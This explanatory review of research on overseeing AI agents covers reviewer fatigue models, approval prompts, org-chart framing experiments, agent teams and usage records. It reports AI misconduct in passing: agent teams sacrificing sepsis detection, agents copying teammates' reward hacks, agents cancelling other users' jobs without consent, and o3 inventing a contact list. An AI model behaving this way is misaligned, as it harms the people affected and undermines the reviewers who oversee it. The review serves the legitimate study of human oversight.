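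Fairly good evidence supports the claim that current interfaces make oversight difficult, but there is less evidence that supervising agents causes a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists exposed to AI in colonoscopy, and brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither group was supervising agents, and lower brain connectivity while writing an essay does not show that the writer has lost a skill.

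Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that people can adapt. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though familiarity with the set-up may explain part of the rise, and their confidence barely changed. People may be able to adapt if they learn about their mistakes, but a team lead often doesn't, for example because a customer who wrongly receives a refund is unlikely to complain.

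### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies in interface design, training, scheduling and the division of roles. They did not test these remedies, but they cite earlier studies, many of which looked at other kinds of work.

The interface remedies include having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, asking them what assumption an approval rests on, and grouping related actions so they can judge them together. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people think before they accepted an answer reduced overreliance on AI advice, although users may dislike such measures. That experiment concerned advice on decisions, not agents carrying out long tasks.

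Better displays for supervising agents have had mixed results. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round of the study, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. A tidy account of an agent's work can therefore mislead reviewers.

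Another approach is to reduce the damage that inattention can do. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" granted permission only within a set boundary, whereas the ordinary "Always Allow" gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. People could still click without reading, but doing so gave the agent less access.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people train by regularly doing the underlying task without AI, learning which errors to expect and learning to recognise when their attention is slipping. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. The case for such practice rests mainly on evidence that unused skills fade. Nobody has yet established how many refunds a team lead would need to process without AI each week to stay competent.

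Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it along with breaks and shared shifts, and cite research on rest and vigilance to support the breaks. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, because approvals in their data rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the passage of time, but they did not test it. Rotation also has a drawback, because someone new to the refund queue would need time to learn the agent's usual mistakes. Bainbridge similarly notes that plant operators would arrive up to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

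Role separation means that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it. If the lead's bonus depends on clearing refunds quickly, the lead has a financial incentive not to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues draw on an analysis of what effective oversight requires. That analysis is a good reason to try role separation, but it does not test whether it works.

They also propose testing reviewers with planted errors. Airport security has long done this with X-ray images of baggage, and researchers have studied how well the results measure a screener's performance. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. If the lead sees about one real error a day, two planted ones would triple the apparent error rate. The retailer could limit the loss of trust by telling the lead afterwards which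 errors it had planted. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge staff.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a company that puts a filter between an agent and its reviewer. The filter scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more actions. The chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action is:

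r(n) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far, and C is the number they can review before they begin to tire. After that, their chance of catching a harmful action falls by s with each further action until it reaches a floor, r_min. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action among the first 25 they review. The chance falls to 60% by the 45th action and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

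A high threshold lets more harmful actions through the filter, while a low one tires the reviewer, who then approves harmful actions by mistake. To find the best balance, Turan ran the model on 125 actions a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software. The set was deliberately difficult, and Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as either needing a person's approval or too dangerous to run at all.

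| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When Turan accounted for reviewer fatigue, reviewing everything gave a worse outcome than reviewing about two-thirds of the actions, whatever the capacity. When Turan ignored fatigue and weighted a missed dangerous action much more heavily than a needless review, the best policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer.

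These results come from a model whose numbers Turan chose rather than measured in people. Turan acknowledges that the result comes from assuming that reviewers tire steadily. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, so a real one would probably let more unsafe actions through. The safety labels are also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45.

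The order of the queue also matters. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, any extra low-risk ones would come last and couldn't tire the reviewer before the important cases. Under Turan's formula, reviewing more actions could then never worsen the outcome, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of harmful actions. A team lead with a day's refunds waiting can sort them this way, but an operator whose agent stops at each prompt has to review actions in the order they arrive.

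### Reviewing fewer actions more carefully

A simpler calculation shows when it is better to review fewer actions. The numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose a company's agents take 200 actions in a day, 4 of them harmful, and a reviewer has 200 minutes. Reviewing every action allows one minute for each, which might give the reviewer a 30% chance of spotting each harmful one. Reviewing only 20 allows ten minutes for each, which might raise the chance to 90% for any harmful action among them.

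| What the reviewer reads | Harmful actions included | Chance of spotting each | Caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 4 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 20, chosen well | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 20, chosen badly | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 20, chosen at random | 0.4 on average | 90% | 0.36 |

The result depends most on how well someone chooses the 20 actions to review. Reviewing them catches more harmful actions than a quick look at all 200 only if the 20 include more than a third of the harmful ones. A random 20 would include only a tenth, and reviewing them would catch less than a third as many as the quick look.

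The comparison also depends on how much a quick look misses. If one minute were enough to spot 70% of harmful actions, reviewing everything would catch an average of 2.8 of the four, slightly more than reviewing only the selection. That rate may be realistic for blatant errors, such as a $4,500 refund for a $45 kettle. The averages also count all harmful actions equally, although the one outside the selection could be the most expensive of the four.

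Choosing which actions people should review can be difficult. On Turan's 125 actions, the filter could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones. Selective review may also work better for one agent than for another that looks equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, possibly because the second system's errors were easier to predict.

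A company may also take a long time to discover that its selection is poor, because nobody reads the other 180 actions. If one of them is harmful each day, a random daily check of 10 would include a harmful action about once every 18 days. The company still needs some random checks, because reviewing only the selected actions would never reveal the harmful ones that the selection misses.

### When many agents act at once

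Time limits supervision before fatigue does. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Suppose the team lead has two hours a day for reviews. With good evidence attached, the refund agent's 60 escalations take half an hour, so the lead could handle four such agents. With a fifth, the lead would have to skip or rush cases.

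Rushing can make reviews worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Naito also shows that a workload growing by a fixed percentage will eventually exceed capacity that grows by a fixed amount. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed number of reviewers delays this by only 2.6 years. However, Naito has not calibrated the model to real data and designed it for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anybody can submit work, whereas a company can decide how many agents it runs.

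"Oversight saturation" occurs when agents act faster, and at a greater scale, than their overseers can follow. The term comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government. Reviewers facing too many requests begin to approve them by reflex, then disengage, and may eventually lose the skills they need. This can go on for a long time before a failure gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence that the reviewers are coping.

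Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking signs of strain, such as the time reviewers spend on each case, the share of decisions they override and the share of planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, they advise the company to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people to maintain their skills. These are recommendations rather than trial results, but the load limit addresses the problem directly, because without one the agents' output determines how fast reviewers must work.

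Several agents working together can also produce errors that no single action reveals. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents share a group chat and a file system. OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with its name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. A reviewer asked to approve creating an empty file would have had little reason to refuse. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have needed to know where the file came from.

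### Supervision without checking every action

A person can supervise agents without approving each action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats overseeing many agents as a problem of where to direct limited attention, with agents passing some decisions up to a person. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that checking every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while looking only at overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They would therefore move much of the human work to before and after the agent acts.

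Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it writes down its rules, constraints and values, and when it must escalate. The agent works within those limits, and afterwards the person inspects its logs and its reasons for what it did, then revises the rules. Baum and colleagues compare this to a manager who sets goals for an employee and later assesses the results without intervening in between. But a manager can ask an employee whether they understand why something matters, and the employee will also have picked up much of that understanding from colleagues. Neither works reliably with an agent, so the person has to spell out those reasons in advance.

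Some developers already work partly like this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, found that they set limits beforehand and planned work with the agent, as well as reviewing its output. In usage records, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent also interrupt it more often than new users do, which suggests that people can let an agent run and still pay attention to it.

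This approach avoids much approval fatigue because it produces fewer prompts, but it still needs human attention. Some of the work moves from the team lead to the architect, who has to foresee what could go wrong. Bainbridge doubted that written procedures could cover everything and noted that operators end up filling the gaps. Baum and colleagues accept that a person may specify the wrong rules or inspect the results badly, and they want people to keep intervening during the work when an escalation condition is met.

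The retailer's wrong lamp refunds cost $1,800 a day, but each was below the $100 limit, so no rule would have stopped them. A weekly report of refunds by product would show the problem without anyone reading hundreds of cases, but by then the retailer would have paid out as much as $12,600. A daily report would cut that to about $1,800 and take the lead a few minutes to read. Neither report would be enough for an agent that could delete the customer database, because it could do all the damage in a single action before anyone checked.

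## Experiments on review, responsibility and team design

Much of the advice on overseeing agents rests on argument or on research into other kinds of work. Researchers can test it directly by changing one thing, such as what a company calls its agent, keeping everything else the same and measuring the difference. If they randomly assign people to each version, a large enough difference between the groups probably comes from the change. Only a few experiments like this concern the work of supervisors or architects, and most took place in simulated workplaces.

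### Agents on the organisation chart

Some companies give an agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. Such an agent often uses the same technology as any other and differs only in its formal position. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether managers check an agent's work differently when they think of the agent as an employee. Their example is an imaginary finance agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders and prepares approvals but cannot release a payment without a manager's signature.

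The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% worked at companies that list AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. Treating agents this way is probably much rarer among companies in general. The sample came from a professional expert network, and a fifth of respondents worked at firms with more than 10,000 employees. A year earlier, the UK government found agents of any kind in roughly 1% of businesses. A workflow chart may also include software that nobody regards as a colleague.

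About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, which were job descriptions for the HR managers and budgets for those in finance. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but chance decided which account of their origin a manager read:

- the manager had drafted them with an AI tool;
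- ALEX-3, an "AI employee" on the manager's team, had drafted them;
- Alex, a human employee on the manager's team, had drafted them.

Across all managers, the label made little difference. Those who read that the drafts came from an AI tool caught 41% of the errors. The AI-employee label lowered this by 0.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. The human label had no detectable effect either.

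Managers whose companies already listed agents on a chart responded more strongly. The table shows the results under the AI-tool label and the percentage-point change under the AI-employee label.

| | All managers: AI tool | Change with AI employee | Agents already on a chart: AI tool | Change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | −0.3 | 37% | −7.1 |
| Managers who asked for a further review at a possible cost | 46% | +2.2 | 50% | +22.1 |
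| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 59% | −1.5 | 51% | −9.3 |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 14% | +3.1 | 19% | +8.4 |

None of the changes across all managers was statistically significant at the 5% level. In the subgroup, requests for further review rose by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. Almost everybody asked for another review when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers attached stakes to the request. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half.

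Published accounts put the subgroup's fall in error detection at anything from 16% to 18%. The latest version of the paper, from July 2026, gives about 16%, as Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, reports. In the March version, that 16% refers to a score called F1, which also penalises false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of errors that the manager caught, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that pointed to real errors. A manager who flags ten passages and finds seven of twenty errors has a precision of 70%, a recall of 35% and an F1 of 0.47. The subgroup's recall fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%.

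Most managers showed no such effect, which is easy to miss in the press coverage. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a notice from the consultancy where three of the researchers work, reports the 18% figure for "more than 1,200 managers" without mentioning the subgroup. Fortune (2026) also describes the fall as though it applied to everyone who saw the AI-employee label.

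### Why the subgroup result is weaker evidence

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies with agents on a chart, the subgroup has about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. A few unusually careful or careless reviewers can noticeably shift the average of a group that small.

The researchers could also have divided the managers in many ways. If researchers check 20 subgroups in which a label has no effect, about one will show a significant effect by chance. Researchers often guard against this by preregistering a study, which means filing their plans before they collect the data. This study's public entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and escalation among the primary outcomes but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers had planned this comparison.

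Wiles and colleagues justify choosing this subgroup by arguing that the phrase "AI employee" will affect only managers who find it believable, and that managers who already see agents on a chart are the most likely to. They also divided the managers by daily AI use, industry and company size, but none of these divisions produced the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the chart is merely a proxy for another factor, such as company size.

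Managers with and without agents on their charts differed most clearly in how the label affected their requests for further review. The difference was less clear for errors caught and was not statistically significant at the 5% level for blame.

The experiment randomly assigned the label each manager saw, but companies chose whether to put agents on their org charts. Managers whose companies had done so were more likely to be in lower managerial ranks and at the very largest firms. The experiment therefore suggests only that managers at these companies check a draft less well when they read that an AI employee wrote it. It cannot show that putting agents on the chart makes managers careless.

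The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and they might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a familiar one. Familiarity alone probably does not explain the result, however, because the human Alex had also been there for six months and managers in the subgroup reviewed Alex's drafts no worse than the tool's.

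### What happened to the missed errors

The experiment ended after managers said whether they wanted a further review. Nobody carried out that review, so Wiles and colleagues could not tell whether the final documents would have been worse.

As a rough calculation, suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors, and that managers who ask for help have missed as many errors as those who don't. Under the AI-tool label, managers catch 37 of every 100 errors, and the further reviews that half of them request catch about 12 more. Under the AI-employee label, managers catch 30, and the further reviews that 72% of them request catch about 19 more. The total is about 49 under either label, but the AI-employee label requires 22 more reviews per 100 managers. If the second reviewer assumes that the first was careful and so catches a smaller share of the remaining errors, the total is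 lower under the AI-employee label.

Wiles told Dunham that the managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". The data also allow a kinder reading, in which managers asked for help when they needed it. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label raised the likelihood that managers asked for help after a poor review, or declined it after a good one, by about 17 percentage points. Part of that increase is automatic, because the average manager caught well under half of the errors, so anyone who asked more often would also be right more often. Even so, a manager who has checked a budget badly ought to ask for help.

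The shift in blame may matter more inside a company than it did in the experiment. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* quotes another manager, who works with an agent named Kevin and whose colleagues ask why Kevin made a mistake. Kevin cannot lose a bonus or face a lawsuit, so if the managers feel less responsible, nobody takes on the responsibility they give up.

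Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who takes responsibility for its errors. This seems sensible, but the experiment did not test it, since no group of managers was told that they were the agent's accountable owner. The experiment also found no sign that the AI-employee label made managers more eager to adopt AI, though a company might use the label for that reason.

Managers' reports of how carefully they review work are a poor substitute for tests like this one. At companies that list AI agents on the organization chart, 66% of managers said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other companies. Yet it was the managers at companies with agents on the chart whose checking got worse when the draft came from an AI employee.

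### When checking improves the result

A small trial in a Japanese hospital measured the quality of the finished documents, which Wiles and colleagues could not do. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned 21 physicians in an eye department either to edit drafts from a language model or to write without one. Seventeen of them produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Specialists then rated the documents without knowing who or what had written them.

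The edited drafts scored higher than the physicians' own documents on most measures of quality. Unedited drafts were the quickest to produce and scored lowest. So the physicians' editing improved the model's drafts, and starting from a draft seems to have helped the physicians too.

Editing drafts did not clearly save time. Writing a summary normally took around seven and a half minutes, and editing one took about a minute less. Writing a referral normally took under three minutes, and editing one took almost a minute more. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 17 physicians only a large difference would have been. The department had also helped to develop the drafting software, and all five raters were among the study's researchers, although they rated blind.

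An older experiment on mammograms had much worse results. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 80% to 20%. The results clearly show automation bias, though the experimenters first gave ten correct suggestions to build the readers' confidence, then made nearly a third of the later ones wrong.

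The two studies measured different things, so any explanation for the contrast is a guess. One possibility is that the Kyoto physicians could compare the draft with the patient's record line by line, whereas a radiologist has to judge an image, and a confident suggestion can change what they see in it. At the online retailer, a team lead who checks a refund amount against the order record is like the physicians, while one who has to decide from a photo whether a coat is worn or faulty is closer to the radiologists.

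### Rules that people write for themselves

Approving an agent's actions differs from editing its drafts because the reviewer often has only a short description and a yes-or-no choice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through the same simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond anything the user had asked for.

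Some participants answered an approval prompt for every action, and others left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The rest wrote a small permission policy in advance. They chose whether the agent could always go ahead, had to ask first or was never allowed to act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They blocked roughly 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with about 60% for people who answered every prompt and 54% for the automated reviewer. They saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time they spent setting up the rules.

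The rules were rarely too permissive. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment, since people wanted control but put off deciding how to use it.

It is unclear why people who had written rules gave more approvals in response to the same kind of prompt, because the study's three designs differed in several ways at once. The rule writers may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the worst cases. A professional architect might also write firmer rules than people who were new to the task. But the retailer's designer faces a similar temptation, because sending every doubtful kind of refund to the team lead is easier than deciding which kinds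 the agent should never pay.

### A named lead in a team of agents

Architects sometimes divide a job among several agents and expect them to check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with a single agent doing the whole job. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, one agent managed the project and eight each wrote part of the program, all running on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

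The agents' instructions set two incompatible goals. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers tested the software on 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. To reach 95%, it had to treat at least 27 of those 28, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it discharged everyone else, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

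Teams tended to sacrifice patient safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In another task, where a news recommender had to attract views without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An architect therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing its model alone or the same team on a different job.

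Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An agent that had written one part of the program was less likely to run all of it on patient data, so the team was less likely to discover that the program missed sick patients. Agents that discovered this were also less likely to fix it, because the fault lay outside their own part. When the researchers controlled statistically for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4.

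That analysis is only suggestive. A language model identified the behaviours from transcripts and had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased the results, although it had to quote evidence for each behaviour. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap much less well in the recommender task.

The researchers then tried changes to the team. The table gives the average gain in sepsis cases caught over the unmodified team.

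| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document together | 32 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Safety document | 15 |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |

The safety lead, one of the eight programming agents, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any file. The project manager wrote the safety document, which set out what the finished system had to achieve, before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made them more cautious in writing their own parts. On its own, the document helped inconsistently across models.

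Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The single lead probably worked better because one agent then had both a reason to test the whole program and the power to fix it. This resembles the argument for giving each agent one accountable owner, but these teams were made up entirely of AIs, so the result is not direct evidence about people.

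Rejecting bad work may not stop it from spreading either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 59 of 172 programming agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, although an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats they saw.

The pattern partly carried over to ten tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the score above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the initial gap between team and single agent was smaller.

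All the models were Anthropic's, so the remedies may work differently with other companies' models. The remedies also involve a tradeoff between safety and cost. Software that catches more sepsis cases leads to more patients being treated, which costs more, and a program that recommended treatment for everyone would get a perfect safety score. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's balance between the two as their target, but a hospital might want a different one.

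At the retailer, a designer might have one agent read the refund policy, another inspect the photo and a third make the payment. The policy agent confirms that the coat is within 30 days, the photo agent confirms the torn seam, and the payment agent pays, but none of them checks whether the customer has already had a refund for the same coat. Having the agents review each other might not catch this if each checks only whether the others did their own parts correctly. Based on the experiment's results, the designer would make one agent responsible for the whole refund and let it block the payment.

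### One agent each or one for everyone

The agents in those teams shared a goal, but agents that work for different people often compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied what happens when several people's agents need the same limited resource. It compared giving each person a separate agent with having one coordinator agent serve everyone. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

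| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes before a release | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

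In a fourth setting, people's agents arranged group meals and trips, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The agents failed for different reasons in different settings. In the computing budget setting, many did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to 16. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a good group score can hide harm to the people whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

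In the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Missing information was not usually the cause, since even when a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually had every fact it needed in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. Messaging did not reliably help. For most models, agents that could not message each other did as well or better, perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes.

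In the group orders, messages often arrived too late to be useful. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the special request, but it had the request in view when it ordered only about half to two-thirds of the time.

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each problem, but none worked in every setting. A lead agent that ranked jobs by value helped the computing team outperform the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with 16. In the clinic, clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers said raised success from 71% to 95%. For group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. When software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them.

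A lead therefore seems to help when nobody is setting priorities, but to do little when a message goes unread. An architect would need to find out which problem a team has before adding another agent. The researchers used language models to help write the scenarios, and real users might notice a stalled job and step in, so the size of the gaps could be quite different in a company.

The coordinator also has the advantage of reading everyone's requests, which some companies cannot allow. A retailer's agents and its suppliers' agents, for example, may have to stay separate to protect confidential prices. If they share a delivery calendar, the architect can still build the check into the calendar, so that no agent can confirm a slot while it has unread messages about that slot.

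## Usage records: how people shift from approving to monitoring

Companies that sell agents record how people use them at work over many months, including when they interrupt an agent or turn off its approval prompts. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but nobody assigned those people at random, so a difference between new and experienced users can have several causes.

Most of the detailed records come from programming, and most show one person working with an agent in real time. They therefore show how an operator's job begins to resemble a supervisor's, but contain less information about supervisors of unattended agents, such as the refund team lead.

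### More auto-approval and more interruptions

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses two sets of records. One consists of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in which Anthropic can follow work from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API. The tool calls cover many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions. To protect privacy, Anthropic's model Claude, rather than human reviewers, classified the transcripts.

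By default, Claude Code asked for approval before each action, but users could switch to auto-approve. Among users with fewer than 50 previous sessions, about 20% of sessions ran entirely on auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn begins when the agent starts on a request and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

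Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. People who answer approval prompts can refuse a bad action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they switch to auto-approve, they have to watch the work and step in when needed. At the online retailer, the clerk would stop approving refunds one at a time and watch them go through, pressing a stop button when one looked wrong.

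The technology news site The Decoder wrote of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Something besides the switch to auto-approve probably contributed to the extra interruptions. If only the share of auto-approved sessions had changed, from 20% to 40%, and the interruption rates with and without auto-approve had stayed the same, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns on auto-approve and only 1% of other turns for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, though this rough calculation assumes that all sessions have the same number of turns.

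The product's default settings probably explain some of the rise in auto-approval. Everyone started with approval prompts, and some people may have wanted auto-approve all along but taken a while to find it. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a similar pattern at another company, where developers started with approval prompts and switched to an autonomous mode as their confidence grew. This supports the general pattern, but it is an observation by the team that built the agent.

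In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts by default on several plans. Newer users may therefore skip the stage of approving each action, and later figures on auto-approval will not be comparable with those from February.

Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on more complex tasks, so harder work would raise the interruption rate even if nobody watched more closely. Tasks did get harder for users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long a skilled person would need for each request. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request worth eight hours or more rose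 from 2.1% to 25.6%.

The share of users on auto-approve could also rise without anyone changing their habits, if cautious users are more likely to leave. Suppose 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the auto-approvers and 20 of the others are still active after 750 sessions, the share on auto-approve has risen from 20% to 43%.

The people who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual. The auto-approve figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the figures five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Individual preference also seems to matter a great deal. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, the autonomy people gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. Tracking the same users from their first session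 would show how much each of them changed.

Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, which is evidence against the idea that they simply turn off the prompts and stop watching, because someone who isn't watching cannot interrupt. But this rate is an average, and it would be the same if half of them interrupted 18% of turns and the other half never interrupted.

A study of GitHub reviewers by Yu and colleagues also provides some evidence of declining scrutiny. The reviewers requested changes in 11.2% of their earlier reviews of agents' code and 5.6% of their later ones. They took longer over the later reviews, but either closer reading or a growing backlog could explain that.

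### What independent records add

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the final code the agent had written. This range is close to Anthropic's figure for new users and well below its figure for experienced ones.

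The interruption rate stayed roughly level from January to September 2026. The records from Baumann and colleagues support the general level of interruptions that Anthropic reported. They do not show whether interruptions rise with experience, because the rate was tracked by date, not by how long each person had used the agent.

They also show that people do most of their correcting after the agent has finished. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. The 46% figure is approximate because a language model identified the pushback, and it agreed with human judgement on only 79% of test prompts. Even so, counting only approvals and interruptions would miss most of the oversight in these sessions.

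In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly when it strayed from the task's intent or scope. These are self-reports, and in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, how careful managers said they were was a poor guide to how well they checked.

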